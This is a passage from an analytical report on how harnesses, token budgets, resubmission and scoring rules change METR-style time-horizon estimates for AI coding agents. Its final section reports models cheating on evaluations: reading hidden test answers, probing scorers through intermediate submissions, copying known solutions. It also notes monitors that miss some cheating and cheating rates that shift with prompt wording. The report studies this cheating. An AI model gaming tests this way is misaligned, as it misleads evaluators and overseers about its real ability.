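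A rough calculation can turn METR's percentages into ratios of horizons. On the new suite, the 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 117 to 480 for GPT-5. Suppose that each model's horizon is equally uncertain in both harnesses and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the best estimate of each ratio, with a 95% range in brackets:

| Horizon in product ÷ horizon in METR's harness | If METR drew separate samples | If shared samples halved the noise |
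|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code ÷ ReAct | 1.0 (0.36–2.8) | 1.0 (0.60–1.7) |
| GPT-5, Codex ÷ Triframe | 0.58 (0.22–1.6) | 0.76 (0.46–1.3) |

Halving the noise is an assumption, but the Vivaria comparison makes it plausible. When both were measured on the same set of old tasks, a model's two horizons typically differed by a factor of about 1.28, close to what half the noise would produce. Five models are too few to estimate the noise precisely, and some of the difference was probably a real harness effect.

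On these figures, Claude Code could have lengthened Opus 4.5's horizon by half without METR finding a significant difference. For GPT-5, a gain of that size from Codex looks unlikely but not impossible. The test does rule out very large effects. The 33-fold gap that Naam reported between extrapolated METR horizons and OpenAI's internal data is far too large for the harness to explain, at least for these models and tasks.

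The ranges apply to software tasks of this kind in general. On the tasks in METR's suite, the even split between Claude Code and ReAct suggests that Opus 4.5's two horizons were nearly equal, probably too close to tell apart on METR's chart.

The suite has few tasks that can reveal a difference between harnesses for a model as strong as Opus 4.6. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, 82 of the 228 tasks take a person less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of attempts at those. A better harness could hardly raise that rate. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has usable human completion times for just 5 of them.

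Repeated runs don't make up for the shortage of tasks, because runs of the same agent on the same task usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian therefore treat extra runs as largely redundant in their preferred model. Six runs on each of 31 long tasks provide much less information than one run on each of 186 different tasks.

Suppose Opus 4.5 succeeded in Claude Code on five long tasks it failed in ReAct, but failed on two it had completed in ReAct. The net gain of three tasks would raise its success rate on long tasks by about ten percentage points. Near a success rate of 50%, that gain would lengthen the horizon by around 60%. But if the harness made no difference and the results on seven tasks changed at random, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur almost half the time.

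A few tasks can also change the horizon a lot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the drop mainly to tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems in which the agent has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR thinks the improvement is genuine. A harness especially good at optimisation, perhaps because it kept track of the best solution so far, could shift the horizon by a similar amount without helping much with ordinary programming.

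Some well-known weaknesses of time horizons matter less when comparing harnesses. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%, and that including uncertainty about human times widened the intervals by 14%. These adjustments would affect both harnesses in roughly the same way, so they should change the ratio between the two horizons much less than the horizons themselves.

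They don't cancel completely. METR fits a separate slope for each agent, so careless mistakes on short tasks can still move the two 50% horizons apart. METR found that giving all models the same slope improved predictions on tasks left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures. Using one slope for both harnesses would probably also make the comparison more precise, without requiring more runs.

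Testing more models would also help. Nguyen and Fithian's improvement to METR's curve shows up most clearly when they combine all 26 AI systems, and the evidence for most individual systems is too noisy to show it. METR's main harness comparison had only two models, each with a different product. If the noise for each model is a factor of 1.28, testing eight models would narrow the uncertainty about the average effect to around 20% in either direction. This estimate is optimistic because every comparison would use the same tasks, whose peculiarities would not average out.

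### The gains that users noticed in late 2025

Many programmers find METR's result hard to believe. The April post argued that any software engineer could see a dramatic difference between the AI of April 2025 and that of December 2025, and that much of the change came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It cited November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code and many users described a "step-change". The post also argued that METR's chart had been understating the state of the art since May 2025 because METR didn't test models in these products.

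METR had published its comparison two months earlier. After a commenter pointed this out, the critics corrected their post, though one still found the result "really surprising". Another commenter said that harnesses seem to make a large difference on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and at the AI company Cognition. A METR employee posting as LawrenceC replied that METR had tested Claude Code and Codex, and before that other harnesses from the research literature. The employee agreed that the intervals were large and that the suite had too few long tasks.

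METR had already suggested two reasons why the products might not do better in its tests. People mostly use them interactively, and everyday use probably involves a different mix of tasks.

Another weakness in the critics' account is that METR's chart does record a large improvement over 2025. On the new suite, o3, which METR first measured in April, has a horizon of 121 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, a 2.6-fold increase without Claude Code. Because Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code update arrived together, users could easily have credited Claude Code with improvements that came from the model.

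However, METR's comparison doesn't measure how much Claude Code improved during 2025. In April, METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and saw no major improvement over METR's own harness, so Claude Code may have been worse at the time. By February 2026, with Opus 4.5, the two were level. If Claude Code caught up in between, its users would have seen progress from the harness alone.

Some improvements that users care about, such as greater speed, wouldn't lengthen a time horizon. An agent that takes correction well is also more useful, but none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. The critics are probably right that METR's chart leaves out part of what changed for people working with these products, but running the same unattended tasks in Claude Code wouldn't measure it either.

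Their proposal to publish results for both kinds of harness is still good. Regular paired tests would supply the larger sample of models that the February comparison lacked. The critics also pointed out that OpenAI describes GPT-5.3, a newer model, as optimised for coding "in Codex or similar environments". METR's test of plain GPT-5 can't show how much worse such a model would perform outside Codex, but paired tests of newer models would.

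### Whether the result holds for late-2026 models

METR's February comparison appears to be the latest public test of time horizons in both kinds of harness. METR saw no clear advantage for the commercial harness with models as different in ability as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of about one hour, and Opus 4.5, which has one of more than five hours. It concluded that the difference "probably isn't huge" for other recent models either, and expected to keep checking as new ones came out.

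The best models of late 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about a week. If that means 40 hours of work, these tasks are about eight times as long as Opus 4.5's horizon, so it is risky to extrapolate the February result to them. METR's harnesses may also have changed since February. The harnesses it considers for a new model include Claude Code and Codex, so a recent horizon may already come from a commercial harness.

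Repeating the comparison on the suite from early 2026 wouldn't answer the question, because the strongest models can do too many of its tasks. A model that passes nearly every task in both harnesses will score about the same in each, however much one harness helps on harder work. LawrenceC said METR couldn't accurately measure even Opus 4.6's horizon with that suite. METR's horizon page, whose latest logged update is from May, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

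The remaining failures may also be of a different kind. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on hard software tasks in June, the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. A commercial harness could help by prompting the model to ask the user for clarification, but in an unattended test no user is available to answer.

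The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should allow a more informative comparison. METR could run several current models on them in both kinds of harness, using the same bootstrap draws for each model's two results. If the harness matters more on long tasks, the advantage of the better harness should grow with task length, so METR would need to report success rates at each length as well as the two horizons.

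## Experiments that vary the token budget and the number of attempts

METR found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that quadrupling the token budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 to 32 million, barely changed its horizon. On cybersecurity tasks, however, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that a budget 20 times as large made horizons six or seven times as long. That is a far larger change than any METR found between harnesses. Both results are probably right, since the tests differed in task type, starting budget, models and how the testers applied the lower budget.

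### AISI's budget sweeps on cyber tasks

AISI began with *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular published in March 2026. AISI gave agents 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular gave them 1,000 turns, both much more than usual. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models from before November 2025 also gained from larger budgets, but less than newer ones. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the cost of such a test depends mostly on the number of tasks and repeats.

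AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, converted results like these into time horizons. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models available at the time, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI used the same runs for every budget, counting a run as a failure if it hadn't succeeded within that number of tokens, and then fitted a logistic curve to the results.

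A larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents …* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. AISI had earlier published a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, but that figure goes back to late 2024, so comparing it with the 40 to 50 days would mix the effect of the budget with the effect of the different period.

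The 60% figure is rough. A sevenfold gap at the frontier is 2.8 doublings, and with doubling times of about 79 and 45 days, the gap between the two trends doubles about every 105 days. Extended backwards, the two lines meet about ten months before the newest model. That would mean a larger budget made no difference to the best models of that time, but AISI's March study found that older models gained too, so the true trends probably aren't straight.

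The 14-hour estimate is also close to the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure. AISI said it kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in another test because, without it, success rates were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate" (quoted in METR, 2026).

### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks and looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum followed a power law in human time:

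tokens needed = c·t^a

Here t is the time a person needs, c is a constant and the exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if a is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if a is 0.7.

A budget of B tokens therefore rules out tasks longer than about (B/c)^(1/a), however capable the agent is. One of AISI's cyber exercises would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out only on tasks longer than 1 hour 40 minutes. The agent's failures on those tasks then look like a lack of ability when they come from the budget.

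If the token budget were the only limit, multiplying it by 20 would multiply the length of the longest feasible task by 20^(1/a), which is 20 when a is 1 and about 72 when a is 0.7. AISI found that the length grew only six- or sevenfold.

The main reason is probably that the token budget limited the agents more than the models' ability did at 2.5 million tokens, but less at 50 million. At 1.5 million tokens per hour, the small budget allows tasks of up to 1 hour 40 minutes, close to the frontier estimate of 2 hours. The large budget allows 33 hours, more than twice the estimate of 14, so the agents had enough tokens for many longer tasks but still failed them.

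Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes a pattern like this, though with invented data. An agent's horizon at first grows about in proportion to its budget, because larger tasks take more work. Later the returns diminish, and in domains where answers are easy to check, multiplying the budget by eight might only double the horizon. If AISI's models got proportional gains from 2.5 to 10 million tokens and this lower rate from 10 to 50 million, their horizon would grow by a factor of 4 and then by another 1.7, or 6.8 in all. The point at which returns diminish is a guess here, but the example shows how a horizon that at first grows nearly in proportion to the budget can end up about seven times longer on twenty times the budget.

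The law and the horizon also measure different things. The law uses the smallest budget with which any tested model succeeded, out of 20 models on METR's tasks and 11 on AISI's. An 80% horizon requires one model to succeed in four runs out of five, so the budget must also cover that model's slower runs.

The exponent may also be too low. The data include only tasks that some agent solved, and the long tasks among them may be ones that need unusually few tokens. In AISI's own examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, which suggests a steeper relation. If those figures are exactly 1,000, a million and a billion, and a week is 40 hours, the exponent is 1.7 to 1.9. A twentyfold increase in budget would then let agents complete tasks only five or six times as long, close to what AISI observed. But "thousands" could also mean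 tens of thousands, so these examples are too imprecise to establish the exponent.

### Larger budgets on other kinds of tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), by AISI researchers and colleagues, is the broadest test of budgets. It ran six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a single ReAct-style harness on five benchmarks: TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software), FrontierMath (mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations). It also reanalysed AISI's cyber data.

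Large budgets like these depend on compaction. In the earlier example of 2,000 new tokens per step, an agent without compaction fills a 200,000-token context window after using about 10 million tokens in total. It can't use any more, so raising its budget from 10 million to 50 million makes no difference.

McFadyen and colleagues' harness replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens. If the summary is 10,000 tokens long, the agent then rereads an average of 70,000 tokens per step, and a budget of 30 million tokens lasts about 430 steps. After the first summary, average token use per step stops rising, and every 60 steps use about 4 million tokens.

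Every run in the study used compaction, so the results can't show how much it contributed or how often a poor summary caused a failure. They suggest that Claude Code's automatic compaction helps more with a large token budget than with a small one. An agent with 2 million tokens would typically finish or use up its budget before it needed compaction.

The researchers also changed two other rules. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each submission the harness prompted them to consider whether their approach was likely correct, then refine the answer or try something different. In half of the runs, the harness also reported whether the answer was correct. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over the models. The last column compares ten short runs with one long run with the same total number of tokens.

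| Benchmark | Budget: usual → tested | Larger budget | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, with feedback | Ten short runs, best one counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3M → 10M | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M → 30M | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1M → 10M | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5M | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
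| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10M | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |

Tokens matter for software too, even though larger budgets brought only small gains on the two software benchmarks. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The usual budgets there are already large, at least at the top of their range, so most of the benefit came before the starting points in the table.

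HealthBench is a clearer example of a task where a larger token budget doesn't help. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and another 10 million tokens barely improved them. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A model answering a medical question without tools can't check its answer that way.

On SWE-Bench Pro, most runs ended before the agent ran out of tokens. The harness ended a run when a separate model judged that the last three or more submissions were all equivalent, and 92% of the runs without feedback ended this way. Raising the cap from 16 to 30 million tokens could only affect the few runs still going. A harness that pushed the agent toward a new approach might have made better use of the tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs without feedback used the whole budget, and all six models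 were still improving at the cap. However, the threshold for improvement was only one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

### Letting the agent submit again

In METR's tests, the scorer takes the first answer the agent submits. People using Claude Code or Codex can ask the agent to look again, and McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback suggest how much this helps. In those runs, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved, but its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from about 53% on the first submission to about 66%. A gain that large on tasks near the horizon would nearly double the horizon, using the earlier formula with β at 0.86.

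Most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro came within three or four submissions, so a harness could capture much of it with little extra compute by prompting the agent to reconsider its first few answers. On TerminalBench, agents needed up to 14 submissions to get 90% of the gain without feedback, but only 5 when the harness provided feedback on whether their answers were correct.

These figures somewhat overstate the agent's performance, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, while a user normally keeps the last one. The difference doesn't matter on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. An agent that expects more chances may also submit its first answer sooner, which would exaggerate the benefit of letting it try again.

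The condition with feedback resembles a project whose tests catch every mistake. Feedback added little on SWE-Bench Pro beyond what the agents achieved by reconsidering on their own, but on Humanity's Last Exam it raised the gain from 9 points to 25. Telling a model that its answer to a factual question is wrong rules out that answer and prompts it to try another. Most users who ask such a question don't know the answer, so they can't give this feedback.

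### Several attempts and who chooses between them

A token budget can also be split across several independent attempts. The last column of the table compares one long run with ten short ones, counting a task as solved if any of the short runs succeeds. Using several attempts helped much less on software and mathematics than on questions that the model answers without tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short runs did better than the long one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because with smaller budgets each attempt was too short to make much progress.

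Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long run, even though the scorer picked the best of the ten.

An agent that fails a task once usually fails it again, so repeated attempts help far less than they would if they were independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría, who found that an agent's ordinary 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which it has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. If the runs were independent, the ratio would be about seven.

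In Zhao's model, the chance that r runs all succeed on tasks of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks of length r^θ·t. Merlet Echavarría's result implies a θ of about 0.62. For two runs, the chance of at least one success is therefore

2p(t) − p(1.54t)

where p is the success curve for a single run. The first term counts the cases in which both runs succeed twice, and the second removes the extra count. The same method works for four runs. With β at 0.86, the 50% horizon changes as follows:

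| Rule for success | Horizon if runs were independent | Horizon with METR's observed agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 1× | 1× |
| At least one of two succeeds | 2.8× | 1.5× |
| At least one of four succeeds | 6.9× | 2.0× |
| All four succeed | 0.14× | 0.42× |

This calculation assumes that Zhao's model fits METR's data at every task length, so the second decimal of the result means little. But it suggests that four attempts and a perfect scorer would only double a horizon, at four times the cost. METR's published horizons don't include this benefit, because METR counts each of the six runs separately.

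A perfect scorer is rare outside tests. Someone who runs an agent four times benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which result is right. In its July review, METR treats choosing the best of several attempts as part of the harness. It also cites Brown and colleagues' finding that, without an automatic checker, common selection methods such as majority voting stop improving after several hundred samples. But in a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, a language model choosing among submissions closed much of the gap, on some benchmarks, between realistic scoring and counting a task as solved if any submission is correct.

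Ordinary software tests fall in between. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resampling until a solution passes is fundamentally limited when the checker sometimes accepts wrong solutions. Suppose a project's tests accept every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, 91% of the solutions that pass are correct. If it is right only 10% of the time, the share drops to 53%, and more attempts don't raise it. Retrying is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where people would most want to use it.

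### MirrorCode and runs of a billion tokens

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark with much larger budgets. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read its documentation. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

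Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The rebuilt version failed one of 2,001 tests, on a niche command. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, which is at most 4% of what this run cost. One run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600.

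Opus 4.7 did this in a simple harness. The harness Epoch AI describes is a version of ReAct with compaction, a shell, a text editor and a tool that runs the agent's code against some of the tests. To solve a task, the code must pass every test, including hidden ones that make up about a third of the total on average. An agent evidently doesn't need a commercial product to finish software work that takes a person weeks, at least when the specification is exact and the agent can check its progress any number of times.

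The original study, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), found that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The Decoder also reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, but the study reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language of about 61,000 lines. The two accounts may use different size categories or sets of runs.

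MirrorCode isn't a budget sweep, so it can't show how much the horizon grows with each extra million tokens. The models have probably also seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorised code explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they had memorised.

A second benchmark of very long software tasks has lower scores. Desai's talk *SWE-Marathon* presents 20 project-scale tasks. An average attempt used 31 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. The best agent at the time of the talk solved 26%. Agents can use hundreds of millions of tokens on a project without finishing it.

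### Why a larger budget barely helped Opus 4.5

If horizons on METR's tasks responded to budget as they did in AISI's sweep, quadrupling the budget would have multiplied Opus 4.5's horizon by 2.3 to 2.5. METR would very likely have noticed a change that large, because the Vivaria and Inspect measurements of the same model typically differed by a factor of about 1.28.

AISI's sweep started from a budget of 2.5 million tokens and METR's rerun from 8 million. At AISI's rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, 8 million is enough for tasks of up to about 5 hours 20 minutes, which matches Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite. The match is partly luck, because the rate comes from a single cyber exercise. At the same rate, 32 million tokens was enough for tasks of about 21 hours, but Opus 4.5 apparently couldn't do many more of them with that budget. Gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench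 Pro were likewise much larger below 10 million tokens than above.

How much a larger token budget helps depends on the kind of task, even when the model stays the same. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models, including Opus 4.5, on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, in a closely similar harness, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points across the six models. AISI warned in March that METR's results might mean AISI's own findings don't hold for all software tasks.

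The important difference may be how easily the agent can tell whether it has succeeded. MirrorCode tasks also involve software, but agents can test their code at any time, while METR scores an answer only after the agent submits it. The METR employee who replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out not to be very representative of METR's existing suite. So MirrorCode gives little reason to think that a billion tokens would help as much on the average METR task.

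Newer models generally make better use of extra tokens, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period. McFadyen and colleagues compared the gain from each tenfold increase in budget with models' release dates. The correlation, which would be 1 if every newer model gained more than every older one, was 0.94 on cyber tasks and 0.60 on TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro. This helps explain why the frontier gained so much in AISI's sweep. It can't fully explain METR's result, because Opus 4.5 itself kept improving on cyber tasks.

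AISI got its low-budget results by truncating long runs, whereas METR reran Opus 4.5 with a new limit. METR warns in its July review that the two methods agree only if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has 2.5 million tokens may skip some exploration to submit in time, while one that expects 50 million may still be reading files at the evaluator's cutoff. AISI's method could therefore understate horizons at low budgets and exaggerate the gain from raising the budget, though METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

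Such an effect could explain why Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code was still rising near 8 million tokens even though a larger budget barely helped.

The starting budget and the task type together seem enough to explain METR's result. They don't imply that the best models of late 2026 would gain as little on tasks that take a person a week. At 1.5 million tokens per hour, a 40-hour task needs 60 million tokens, more than any budget METR has reported for the models discussed here.

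A customer who stops Claude Code after a million tokens would miss the improvement of about 25% that AISI found between 1 and 10 million tokens. That figure could be a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If it is a relative gain, which is the smaller of the two, success on a task at the horizon would go from 50% to about 62%, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8. A published horizon measured with 8 million tokens or more could overstate what this customer gets by a similar factor.

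Spending more isn't always sensible, however. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A customer would want a budget near the one that minimizes cost per success, while an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability needs a much larger one.

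## How scoring rules for cheating change the estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026) used the same runs to estimate the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under two scoring rules. The estimate was about 11 hours when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The choice of rule changed a published horizon more than any harness or token budget had.

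METR considers an agent to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The automatic scorer often can't detect this, because a cheated answer may pass all its checks.

### Deciding whether a pass counts

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore.

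According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers found real cheating in 14 of them, about 4% of all runs. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of its 95% interval from 10 hours to 6.

METR rescored only unambiguous cases, so doubtful passes still counted. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating in a set of known examples from other models, but it might well do worse on a new trick.

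Human reviewers can also be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, on tasks that tempt models to cheat. When the automatic grader flagged some runs, peralice skimmed them and thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misstated numbers used in its code, which materially changed what the solution did.

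Other scoring decisions add to the effect. When METR counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success and left out the seven problematic tasks described earlier, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 40 tasks, ten at each of four lengths. It passes nine of the 15-minute tasks, eight of the one-hour tasks, seven of the four-hour tasks and six of the 16-hour tasks. Reviewers then decide that it cheated on three of the 16-hour tasks. Fitting the logistic curve to these results, with every task weighted equally, gives:

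| Treatment of the three runs | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 37 hours | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Leave out | 12 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Count as failures | 7 hours | 1 hour 6 minutes |

Counting three of the 40 runs as successes instead of failures raises the 50% horizon by a factor of five. With those successes, the agent passes 60% of the longest tasks, so its 50% horizon lies beyond 16 hours, where there are no tasks to test the curve. If the three runs are failures, it passes 30% of the longest tasks and the horizon falls between four and 16 hours, where the data constrain it much better. The 80% horizon barely changes because it is close to one hour, where the results are the same either way.

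Leaving the runs out treats the three tasks as if the agent would have passed them honestly about as often as other tasks of that length. That is probably too generous, because agents may cheat most on tasks they can't do otherwise. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that some models that don't cheat on standard tasks cheat on harder versions. Counting the runs as failures could be too harsh, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have managed the task without it.

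The best remedy would be to close the loophole and run the task again, but this takes time and may have to be repeated. In a case Rogero describes, researchers at Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, disabled certain commands for reaching GitHub, and agents then looked for a way around the block.

### The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct on its 228-task suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in that harness. In the examples METR gives, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

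| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The pattern resembles the worked example, but the spread is much wider. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's tasks take people 16 hours or more; none takes longer than 30. The two higher estimates therefore extend the curve far beyond any task that METR gave the model. Excluding the cheating runs also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

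METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That fits a horizon of 11 hours far better than one of 270 hours, given that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

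### Cheating on tasks longer than eight hours

Before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 that at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these as runs in which the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". The tasks came from the suite METR introduced in January, according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*.

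Reviewers found cheating in 16% of the runs that the scorer passed on tasks that take people more than eight hours. The true share may be higher, because reviewers may have missed some cheating. The figure doesn't cover shorter tasks or work outside tests.

If an agent passes half of these long tasks before review, removing 16% of its passes leaves a success rate of 42%. Under the earlier conversion from percentage points to hours, with β at 0.86, an 8-point drop across all task lengths would shorten the horizon by about 30%. Metavert's conclusion that cheating inflates the long-task end of METR's curves is true of raw scores. METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure, so only undetected cheating should inflate a published horizon.

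### How the harness affects cheating

A harness can affect how often an agent cheats as well as how well it performs. Some harnesses let an agent submit intermediate answers and see a score before the run ends. This feedback accounts for some of the gains from repeated submissions described earlier. But an agent can also use the score to check whether an exploit worked, and each submission gives it another chance to probe the scorer. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating relied on intermediate submissions. Accepting only one final answer would have prevented that cheating, but it would also have taken useful feedback away from honest runs.

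Hiding some of the tests, as in MirrorCode, is a compromise, but it doesn't stop agents from trying to cheat. Rogero, citing METR's risk report, writes that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on tasks in an early version of MirrorCode. Many of these attempts to cheat may have failed, so the figure doesn't imply that 80% of the results were false.

Agents with access to the web or to a project's history can also take a shortcut by looking up the solution. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. A model acting as auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This should be less of a problem on METR's suite, because most of its tasks are private.

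Telling an agent not to cheat has had mixed results. Rogero reproduces a table from a 2025 METR study in which the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and "Please do not reward hack" reduced the rate to 70%. When the prompt asked the agent to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%.

Newer models may be more sensitive to prompt wording. peralice added one line to the start of a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this one comes from a single environment built to tempt models to cheat. If it holds more widely, one sentence in a harness's prompt could greatly reduce how many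 runs an evaluator has to rescore.

METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol might cheat more or less often in Codex than it did in ReAct.

These differences can distort a comparison of harnesses. Suppose GPT-5.1-Codex-Max legitimately solved the same tasks in two harnesses but also cheated on others in one of them. Using METR's figures for that model, the raw scores would give a horizon of 3 hours 48 minutes in the harness where it cheated and 2 hours 45 minutes in the other. Cheating alone would make the first harness appear to lengthen the horizon by 38%.

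Cheating can't explain the largest gap METR reported for this model. In the Codex trial mentioned earlier, METR estimated the model's horizon at under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness, though the tasks weren't exactly the same. Any cheating METR missed in the Codex runs would have made the Codex estimate too long.

### What the scoring choices mean for users

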